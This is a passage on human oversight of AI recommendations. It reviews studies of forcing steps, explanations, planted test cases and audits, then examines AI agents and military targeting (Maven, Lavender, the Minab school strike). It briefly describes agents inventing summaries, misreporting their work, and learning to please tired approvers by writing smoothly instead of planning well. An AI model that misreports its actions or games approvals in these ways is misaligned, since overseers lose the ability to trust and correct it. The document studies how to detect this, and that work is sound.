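A forcing step is a deliberate obstacle that makes the operator think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. In a common version for AI, the operator records a judgement before seeing the recommendation. The aim is to reduce automation bias.

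*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some rounds, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to complete one of the forcing steps before seeing them, which meant answering first, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Some rounds had no AI.

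| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled correct answers on meals the AI got wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, the steps made no clear difference to accuracy. The averages imply that participants with a forcing step were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% when advice appeared immediately. They seem to have resisted more wrong advice but lost some of the benefit of correct advice.

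If those rates held elsewhere, forcing steps would improve accuracy only when the system was wrong in more than about 20% of cases. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they would prevent about one error per 100 cases and cause about five. This rough estimate uses rounded averages, but it suggests reserving forcing steps for decisions where following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting correct advice.

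The three steps performed about equally well, so deciding first showed no clear advantage over waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose its software by user satisfaction could therefore pick a less safe design.

Tests closer to professional work are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from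 AI recommendations.

Operators who have already committed to an answer may also judge the AI's advice by whether it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage advice more when it matched their own judgement. This is partly reasonable, because two independent judgements that agree are more likely to be right, but agreement is weak evidence when both judgements are based on the same incomplete file.

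Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation takes as long as doing the task unaided. A radiologist who reads the whole scan anyway loses little time, but a caseworker with three minutes per case cannot do this for every claim.

### Explanations and stated confidence

Designers add explanations to help operators spot faulty reasoning, but the explanations can make operators less likely to notice it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

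In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with an AI system's help. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

For a benefits recommendation, "the March payslip shows £400 more than the recorded income" would be a useful explanation because a caseworker can check the payslip. A list of the weights on 20 inputs could take longer to check than the benefits claim itself.

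In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) criticise medical software that justifies a dose with scores such as +0.12 for age and −0.08 for blood pressure, because a nurse needs to know why the dose makes sense for this patient. Drawing on fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts, they propose that language models write explanations in clinical terms. Their work shows what nurses want from an explanation, but not whether such explanations would help them catch a wrong dose. A fluent clinical argument might make a wrong dose more convincing, just as the easily understood explanations made wrong recommendations more convincing to the clinicians choosing antidepressants.

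Displaying the AI's confidence is meant to show the operator which recommendations to doubt. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence beside its explanation when it was unsure made no clear difference. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people trust the system at the right times but did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggest that accuracy also depends on whether the person knows something that makes up for the system's errors. An operator without independent information can only guess when a recommendation is shown to be doubtful.

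Confidence figures also have to be accurate, so about 90% of the cases a system marks as 90% certain should turn out correct. An organisation can check this only by collecting outcomes. A warning about what is unusual in a case may be more useful than a percentage. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told participants that a flat had an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the model's weights no longer harmed their performance.

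### Displays of goals, reasoning and projections

An operator who supervises a drone or a robot has to follow a plan that keeps changing. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 for displays of this kind. It has three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situational awareness:

1. what the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve;
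2. why it chose this plan, including the limits it is working under;
3. what it expects to happen next, and how uncertain that is.

A convoy-planning system might display "rerouting north", then "main road not scanned", then "arrival in 12 minutes, low risk of attack". This is meant to keep the operator aware of what the system is doing and why.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed experiments on displays meant to make automated agents more transparent. They found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload. These benefits are not guaranteed, however. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), researchers tested displays for people directing groups of robots. They predicted that one combination of display and control method would raise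 awareness and lower workload, but the results did not support this.

All three levels of information on the display (the system's goal, reasoning and projection) come from the system's own data. If a missile launcher has moved since the last scan, the display will show a clear goal and a sensible reason but a false projection.

### Supplying the facts that filtering removes

Linking each claim in a summary to its source can help readers catch false statements. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

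Links to sources protect only people who open them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Links also don't show users what the AI left out.

Access to the raw data covers more of these gaps. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with a simulated Mars landing. Participants decided whether to land a probe, saw an AI system's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Before their first decision, some saw the data the AI used to plan the landing: satellite positions, dust storm locations and the required entry angle. Others saw only charts of the planned descent. There were two experiments with 90 people each. The AI was always right in one, while in the other it was right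 60% of the time and failed in particular weather.

When the AI was wrong, participants who had seen the facts agreed with it less often in their final decisions, but they still followed roughly 40% of its wrong recommendations. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Participants in the experiment had no time limit, unlike people in most offices and wards.

Everyone in the Mars experiments decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, but the people who lacked the facts still followed wrong advice most often. Requiring operators to decide first therefore does little if they lack the facts they need. But the groups with the facts also learned the AI's judgement of the landing conditions, which was always correct, and this may explain part of their advantage.

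Raw data can overwhelm a busy operator. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend showing each figure beside its past values, expected values and related measurements. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can repeatedly set off a hospital alarm, and showing the runner's usual rate would make clear that the alarm is set wrongly for this patient. Their 14 design rules come from published research and from practitioners who used them to assess displays, not from counts of the errors that operators caught.

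#### Facts the model did not use

A list of the facts a model ignored should help operators avoid counting the same fact twice. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports that child-welfare call screeners have told interviewers they want this information. The researchers then tested the idea with 664 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. Some participants got reminders of which facts on the screen the model had not used.

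The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. Among people with little experience of house prices, drawing attention to the unused facts only during training made estimates worse. Reminders beside each house reduced that harm.

This result conflicts with the demand-forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, where error fell by 25% after participants learned which features the algorithm used. One possible reason is that everyone in the house-price experiment saw the true prices of 12 houses before the test, so they may already have learned how far to trust the model. The list is easy to provide, but an organisation should not assume that it improves decisions.

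#### Evidence against the recommendation

A display can also show the evidence that contradicts a recommendation, such as the payslip that undermines a finding of fraud. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary recommendations with a display that gave evidence for and against each possible answer and recommended none of them. People who used the evidence display decided more accurately and relied less on the system, although they relied on it slightly too little when it was right.

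A simpler version asks operators why the recommendation might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that this reduces overreliance, apparently based on the meal experiment. None of the three forcing steps in that experiment included this question, so the experiment is weak support for this remedy. In either version, a document that never entered the system cannot appear as evidence against the recommendation.

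### Letting the operator control the filter

Operators who can re-sort the cases and open any of them do not depend entirely on the system's selection. People who try oversight soon ask for these controls. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the system's, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

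The participants then designed their preferred screens. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers, and they suggested concentrating on unusual answers and those given zero or full marks. They also asked for the AI's confidence, the reasons for its marks, and a clear description of their job. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only one for finishing the whole task.

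In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months studying eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, giving feedback on at least five a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length, a page for sharing interesting cases, and several other tools. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions.

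Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their interventions mattered, which the researchers attribute to the tutors not seeing their feedback change the assistant. A better screen cannot fix this, because an organisation has to act on the feedback and tell the overseers what it did.

The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, with or without the filter. Tutors liked the filter partly because it let them pick the most stimulating conversations, so they might miss mistakes in dull ones. One safeguard would be to let operators choose most of their cases and assign the rest at random.

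### Checking the filter and the operator

Better displays help only with the cases an operator opens. Random checks of cleared cases need large samples, but sampling more heavily just below the threshold can reduce the number of scans needed. Suppose that, of the 30 true cases in the earlier example's 94,555 cleared scans, half are among the tenth with the highest scores. Checking 1,000 scans from that tenth would find 1.6 missed cases on average, compared with 0.3 for 1,000 scans from the whole pool. The reviewer still needs to check some of the other scans, because a filter can give a very low score to a kind of tumour that was absent from its training data.

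#### Planted test cases

Airport security tests its screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial. Managers know which X-rays contain an inserted weapon, so they can measure how often each screener detects a threat without waiting for a real one.

Planting artificial targets among real cases may also keep screeners alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting targets makes them less rare, but it can also lead operators to flag cases on weaker evidence, which would produce more false alarms.

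When an organisation plants a test case with a known answer, the point at which it adds the case determines what it tests. A hospital that adds a scan showing a known bleed to those the software has already flagged tests only the radiologist. If it adds the scan before the software sorts them, it also tests the software. Wrong recommendations are good test cases too, because they show whether operators will override them. But planted errors cover only failures that somebody thought of, so a high score on them is weak evidence that operators would catch a new kind.

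#### Independent second readers

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, provided they do not both miss the same ones. If each reader independently misses 20% of the system's errors, together they miss 4%. But if both miss the same errors because they read a summary that omits a relevant fact, together they still miss 20%.

The second reader should reach a judgement before seeing the first reader's, and preferably start from the original record. The Spanish breast-screening trial showed that even two independent readers can still make mistakes. A second reading also roughly doubles the work, and each reader may be less careful if they expect the other to find the problem.

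#### Practice without the system

Regularly working without the AI is supposed to preserve the skills people need to override it. Aviation offers some evidence about which skills need this practice most. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

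If doctors' skills fade in the same way as pilots', doctors should practise whole diagnoses without the software, not only handling the instruments. The study of pilots measured how well their skills had lasted but did not assign them to a practice programme, so it cannot show how much practice is enough. Unaided practice is slower, and with real patients it can mean giving up the software's help.

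#### Tracking whether overrides were right

A useful log of decisions records the operator's first judgement, the recommendation, the final decision and what later turned out to be true. A manager can use it to distinguish operators whose changes to the recommendations improve decisions from those whose changes make them worse, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did with judges. The log is more useful if operators record their first judgement before they see the recommendation, because it then shows what they thought without the advice.

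The log needs a sample of accepted recommendations as well as overrides, or it will miss the wrong advice that operators followed. It will also lack outcomes that the decision itself makes impossible to observe, such as what jailed defendants would have done if released. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for falling review times alongside steady approval rates, but warn that this is workplace surveillance. Operators who know that managers count their overrides may change how often they override without improving their judgement.

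### AI agents that act in many steps

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in a series of actions, such as searching records, editing files and sending messages. Its overseer has to judge the plan as the agent carries it out, as well as the final result. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 39%, assuming the errors are unrelated. A person who spends 20 seconds approving each step will need about 17 minutes, and will probably stop reading long before the end.

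Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". They also describe research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They argue that long use of agents erodes the attention and skill that oversight requires. Their position paper collects remedies from older research on automation and gives reasons to try them on agents, but it doesn't measure how well they work there.

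Deciding before seeing the AI's output is harder when the AI is an agent that takes many actions. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's, but an overseer can't write down an agent's 50 actions in advance. The overseer could instead decide beforehand what the agent may do without permission. Mitchell and colleagues propose such limits, along with explicit checks before any action with serious consequences. They also suggest grouping related actions so that the person can review a finished piece of work. Grouping reduces the number of approvals, but a mistake may do damage before the group is complete.

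Planted cases and audits should transfer better to AI agents because they do not depend on the overseer being alert at the time. A tester can ask an agent to summarise a file that the tester has deleted, and see whether the agent reports the missing file or invents a summary. An auditor can compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions, which takes time, as checking a summary against the original record does.

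Agents also pose a danger that a fixed risk score does not. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if developers train an agent on its users' approvals, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly could reward it for writing smoothly rather than planning well. To prevent this, they want developers to check approvals against a separate measure of how well people were overseeing the agent before using the approvals for training.

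### Matching remedies to failures

The evidence ratings in the table concern whether a remedy helps people catch errors, not whether they like using it.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first and other forcing steps | Automation bias | Mixed: more wrong advice rejected in some tests, no overall gain in accuracy |
| Explanations | Faulty reasoning the operator cannot see | Mixed: helpful when quick to check, otherwise sometimes harmful |
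| Stated confidence | Not knowing which advice to doubt | Weak: trust better placed, accuracy unchanged |
| Goals, reasoning and projections | Losing track of what the system is doing | Moderate: a favourable review, but not every test succeeded |
| Source links | False statements in summaries | Moderate for false statements; no help with omissions |
| Raw-data access | Facts missing from the display | Moderate: less wrong advice followed in a simulation |
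| List of facts the model did not use | Counting a fact twice or ignoring a new one | Mixed: two experiments disagree |
| Evidence against the recommendation | One-sided presentation | Limited: one favourable comparison |
| Operator control of the filter | Dependence on the system's choice of cases | Weak: users valued it, but the study did not count errors caught |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | True cases the filter cleared | Strong for measuring misses, if the sample is large enough |
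| Planted test cases | Lapses in attention and unknown detection rates | Good for measuring detection of known errors; less certain for improving it |
| Independent second readers | One person's misses | Moderate, and only if the readers' errors differ |
| Practice without the system | Loss of skill | Indirect: skills fade unevenly, but the right amount of practice is unknown |
| Tracking whether overrides were right | Careless overrides and unnoticed bad advice | Good for identifying poor overrides where outcomes are known; less certain for reducing them |

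## Military targeting from sensor data to strike approval

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. The officer who approves a strike has to catch any error beforehand, because a strike on the wrong building cannot be reversed the way a wrongly stopped benefit payment can. The officer often has to do so using evidence that the recommending software helped to select.

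Decision-support software differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), autonomous weapons act only while forces carry out a mission, whereas militaries use decision support in several phases of targeting. But if a commander approves every recommendation within seconds, the software has nearly as much influence over the strike as an autonomous weapon would.

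### One target from sensor to approval

In an invented example, a drone films a truck at a farm. The truck carries a water-well drilling rig that looks like a rocket launcher from above.

| Step | What drops out | What the approving officer can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data: the drone films the farm for 40 minutes | Everything outside the picture, and everything before and after the flight | When the drone filmed, and whether another can look again |
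| Fusion: software joins the video to a radar track and an intercepted phone call | Disagreements between the sources | The original reports, if the system links to them |
| Detection: a model gives the label "launcher" a score of 0.71 | The second most likely label, "drilling rig", and all objects below the threshold | The full video |
| Nomination: an analyst or a program proposes the truck as a target and assembles a file | Evidence that the file omits, such as a remark about wells in the phone call | Whether the file supports its own conclusion |
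| Prioritisation: software ranks the truck and matches it with an aircraft | Lower-ranked targets, and perhaps the option of waiting | The rest of the list |
| Legal and collateral review: specialists judge whether the strike is lawful and estimate the harm to civilians | Doubt about what the truck is | The assumptions, such as how many people are at the farm at that hour |
| Approval: the officer authorises the strike, refuses it or asks for more | Nothing new, but the earlier losses remain | The file, and whatever else there is time to request |

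The officer could still catch the mistake by watching the full video, which might show the crew setting up the drill. A cropped still image labeled "launcher" provides much less information. But the officer will open the video only if there is time and some reason to doubt the label.

Fusion errors are harder to see. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives an example in which radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 mph and a camera measures it at 38. Software that allows for each sensor's delay and angle can treat the two readings as one vehicle. If there were two vehicles, the file would combine their movements, and the officer would see a single, clean track.

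Fusion products also filter events. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar, ships' tracking signals and social media posts. Its maker, Palantir, says users can set rules that trigger automatic notifications. These rules save analysts from watching every feed, but an event that fits none of them produces no notification.

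The lawyer reviewing a strike usually has to take the identification as given. A lawyer who reads "rocket launcher, two civilians nearby" may correctly conclude that the strike is lawful on those facts. But if the truck is a drilling rig with a crew of four, the strike endangers six civilians, four of whom the estimate counts as fighters. The estimate may also omit a person in the farmyard whom the software fails to detect, just as a radiologist who reviews only flagged scans misses tumours in scans the software didn't flag.

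### Maven's staffing and speed

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders.

Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also say Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, the time figure may be the staffing figure restated. Neither figure comes with a rate of wrongly identified targets.

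A smaller staff may also have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Suppose five analysts handle a file and each independently has a 10% chance of spotting an error. At least one of them would catch it 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a single analyst. Faster software could make up for this if the remaining analyst used the time saved to check the evidence, but not if commanders used that time to approve more targets.

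*Killing By Code*, a briefing by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, cites an investigation by Airwars and the Independent into a series of American strikes in February 2024. The United States said at the time that it had used Maven to assist the strikes, and it later accepted that a civilian had died in them. The death does not show that Maven identified the wrong target, since a strike on the right target can also kill a bystander.

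### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two recommendation systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was male. Abraham also reported that the military had examined a sample of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90% of them correct.

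If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male would catch an error only when the person was a woman or girl, so it would not catch one when a man had the same name as a fighter or had a fighter's old phone.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It has said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

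Records of how long each review took could settle the dispute over whether reviews lasted only seconds, but the Israeli military has not published them. Longer reviews would not settle whether the targeting was careful enough, because a commander who accepts a low confidence level accepts more wrong targets, and an analyst with 20 minutes can correct them only with information beyond the data that produced the score.

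*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that human rights organisations, including Amnesty International, and an independent UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through its reported use of Lavender. Israel denies the accusation.

### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the American operation, has said that AI systems helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly while humans decided what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites both his statement and a March Washington Post report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets.

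The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is less clear. Anthropic supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a June Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

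Other reports say that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The similar numbers of suggestions and strikes do not show that Claude chose the sites that the forces hit. Planners also worked partly from a library of known sites, so a "suggested" target may have been an old entry that the software moved up a list.

#### The strike on the school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ:

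- The Straits Times and The Decoder give an estimate of 120 children.
- NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* gives more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.
- A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gives 168 civilians.
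- Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

The lowest figure covers only children, which explains part of the gap. But 157 and 168 are both totals that come at least partly from UN sources.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the main database planners use to develop targets. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

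The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019, and the commercial images show that the walls and play markings were already there by then. The officials' images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognising a school.

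Haste and staff cuts made a check less likely. In Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by NDTV, more than two dozen current and former officials blamed the failures on outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule for finalising targets, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's account that staff reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets within days. Such work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

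If 20 people each spent ten hours a day reviewing 1,000 targets, they would have an hour for each target over five days, or 12 minutes if they had to finish in one day. An hour might be enough to find a recent picture of a school, provided the reviewers knew they needed one. Central Command may have had many more than 20 reviewers.

#### What the inquiry has established

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a July CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a mid-October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff it would not be published until after 3 November at the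 earliest. It was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

Without the report, AI's role in the mistake is not established. Central Command has confirmed that it used AI in the campaign, and Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Such a recommendation could mean that a model misread an image, or only that the software passed on a false database entry. The published details of the 2019 note and the unlinked systems fit the second explanation better. Nothing published shows that an AI system ordered the strike by itself.

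David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Livingstone cites former officials who blamed people, not AI. Both views are compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a person can make the final decision and still rely on a recommendation based on a false record.

### Why approval does not correct the database

An approval changes a target's status on a strike list but not the record that describes the site, which another office usually maintains in another system. Planners copy the classification from that record into a file, which the lawyer and the commander then read. All of them can do their jobs properly without anyone re-examining the site.

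Even if a commander rejects a target because its record is wrong, the error may remain. If nobody sends the reason to the office that maintains the record, the next planner will find the same entry.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that officials reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the database. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. American forces also have an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

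Repeated reviews can make a false entry look well confirmed. Suppose an officer considers a site equally likely to be military or civilian, then receives three reports that it is military. Each report is four times as likely to appear if the site is military than if it is civilian. If the reports are independent, the odds that the site is military rise to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or a probability of about 98%. If all three repeat one database entry, they count as a single report, and the probability is only 80%.

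To correct an entry, someone needs recent information from a different source and a way to change the record. The analyst in 2019 had the information, but the note never reached the database.

### The military case for AI

Many targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from Minab and think the military needs more automation. The database was old and slow, and it relied on people to type in updates. The Straits Times reports that several experts want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

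Software that looks for outdated entries in a target database could work well even if it made mistakes. Suppose a database contains 1,000 sites, of which ten have changed from military to civilian use. A program compares each entry with recent images and public maps, flags eight of the ten, and wrongly flags 50 others. Analysts who spend two hours on each flagged site would need 116 hours, compared with 2,000 to review every site. They would miss two of the changed sites, but a check that used only the old database would miss all ten. Drone Wars UK reports that Palantir has added a feature for reviewing targets again.

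Speed has military value because a launcher may fire or move before a slow staff can act. It can also protect civilians, since people have less time to enter a building between the last check and the strike. Drones, satellites and intercepted messages supply more data than people can read, so analysts working without software also filter the evidence, leaving most of it unread.

These benefits depend on whether commanders use the time saved to re-examine doubtful targets or to strike more targets.

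### Can someone judge from evidence that an agent selected?

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that a human decision at the end of the chain is not enough if an agent built on a language model has fused the data. She accepts that people can meaningfully oversee some military AI, such as systems that recognise objects for certain weapons.

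In her example, a commander tells an agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent interprets the request and divides it into smaller tasks. It can compare feeds from many sensors and report that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. It may also send another sensor for a closer look, or use its memory of earlier missions to decide how much confidence is enough. Engineers had to program most of these choices into older software in advance, but an agent's language model makes them during the mission, including when to consult a person.

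The argument has four steps:

1. Human judgement counts only if it is a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
2. Why a force strikes one target and not another depends mainly on the intentions behind the mission and the data about possible targets.
3. An agent that fuses data and manages the battle processes both of these.
4. The remaining human judgement therefore does not explain the outcome, so it does not meet the requirement for human judgement over the use of force.

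Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor decides to bring charges and signs the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the wrongful charge.

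#### Objections and replies

Davidovic accepts that human judgement need not appear at every step, but she argues that judgement exercised when people design and test an agent no longer serves its purpose if it is too far removed from the outcome. An agent that creates its own sub-goals and changes its plan may act in ways that neither the developers' nor the commander's intentions explain.

People might instead supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this option more seriously, but she thinks an agent makes too many choices for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret them. The person would then be judging whether that system works properly rather than whether the building is a school. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

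She also considers the objection that a person still makes the final decision on each target. She responds by comparing that person to the prosecutor, whose signature was necessary for the charge but does little to explain it.

Davidovic does not fully address a further objection. Commanders have always depended on evidence that others selected, and nobody concludes that a general who reads a staff summary exercises no judgement. She could answer that human analysts keep human judgement in the chain, and that a commander can question them about what they left out. This answer shows that replacing analysts removes some human judgement, but not that the commander's own judgement becomes worthless or that it was much better informed before.

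In the prosecutor example, a careful prosecutor would ask whether the suspect has an alibi, and a defence lawyer would eventually produce the video. If the prosecutor had a week and never asked about an alibi, that failure would be part of the explanation too. But no one in a kill chain represents the people in the building. The nearest equivalent to a defence lawyer is a team that looks for signs of civilians, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the Pentagon had cut such teams before Minab.

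People could supervise an agent without reviewing every choice it makes. They could reconstruct a random sample of its recommendations from the raw data and measure how often it omitted something important. The results would help a military decide whether to keep using the agent, but would come too late for a target that forces had already struck.

Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one military AI system may not apply to another. At Minab, for example, an old database entry could have misled a commander without any language model. Davidovic says it is unclear how far militaries have gone in using AI agents for data fusion. She points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

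Davidovic's argument is most convincing when the officer sees only the agent's file and has no time to request more. It is weaker when the officer has independent information, as the Allegheny call screeners did when their software displayed wrong scores. The difference is partly one of degree, and her proposals reflect this. She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and wants limits on how far removed human judgement can be from the outcome. She also recommends testing people and machines together, adding guardrails that no language model interprets, and no longer treating human approval as the central safeguard.

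### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict already covers strikes that involve AI. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

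What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew under fire may have only seconds to decide, while planners preparing to strike a fixed site can usually get a recent image. An approval based on a seven-year-old image would be hard to defend if newer ones were easy to obtain. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse if the attacker set the schedule.

Article 52 also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a place such as a school is civilian. This protects people only if someone who can stop the strike knows about the doubt. That information can be lost in the kill chain when a score of 0.71 is reported only as "launcher" or an analyst's note stays in a separate system.

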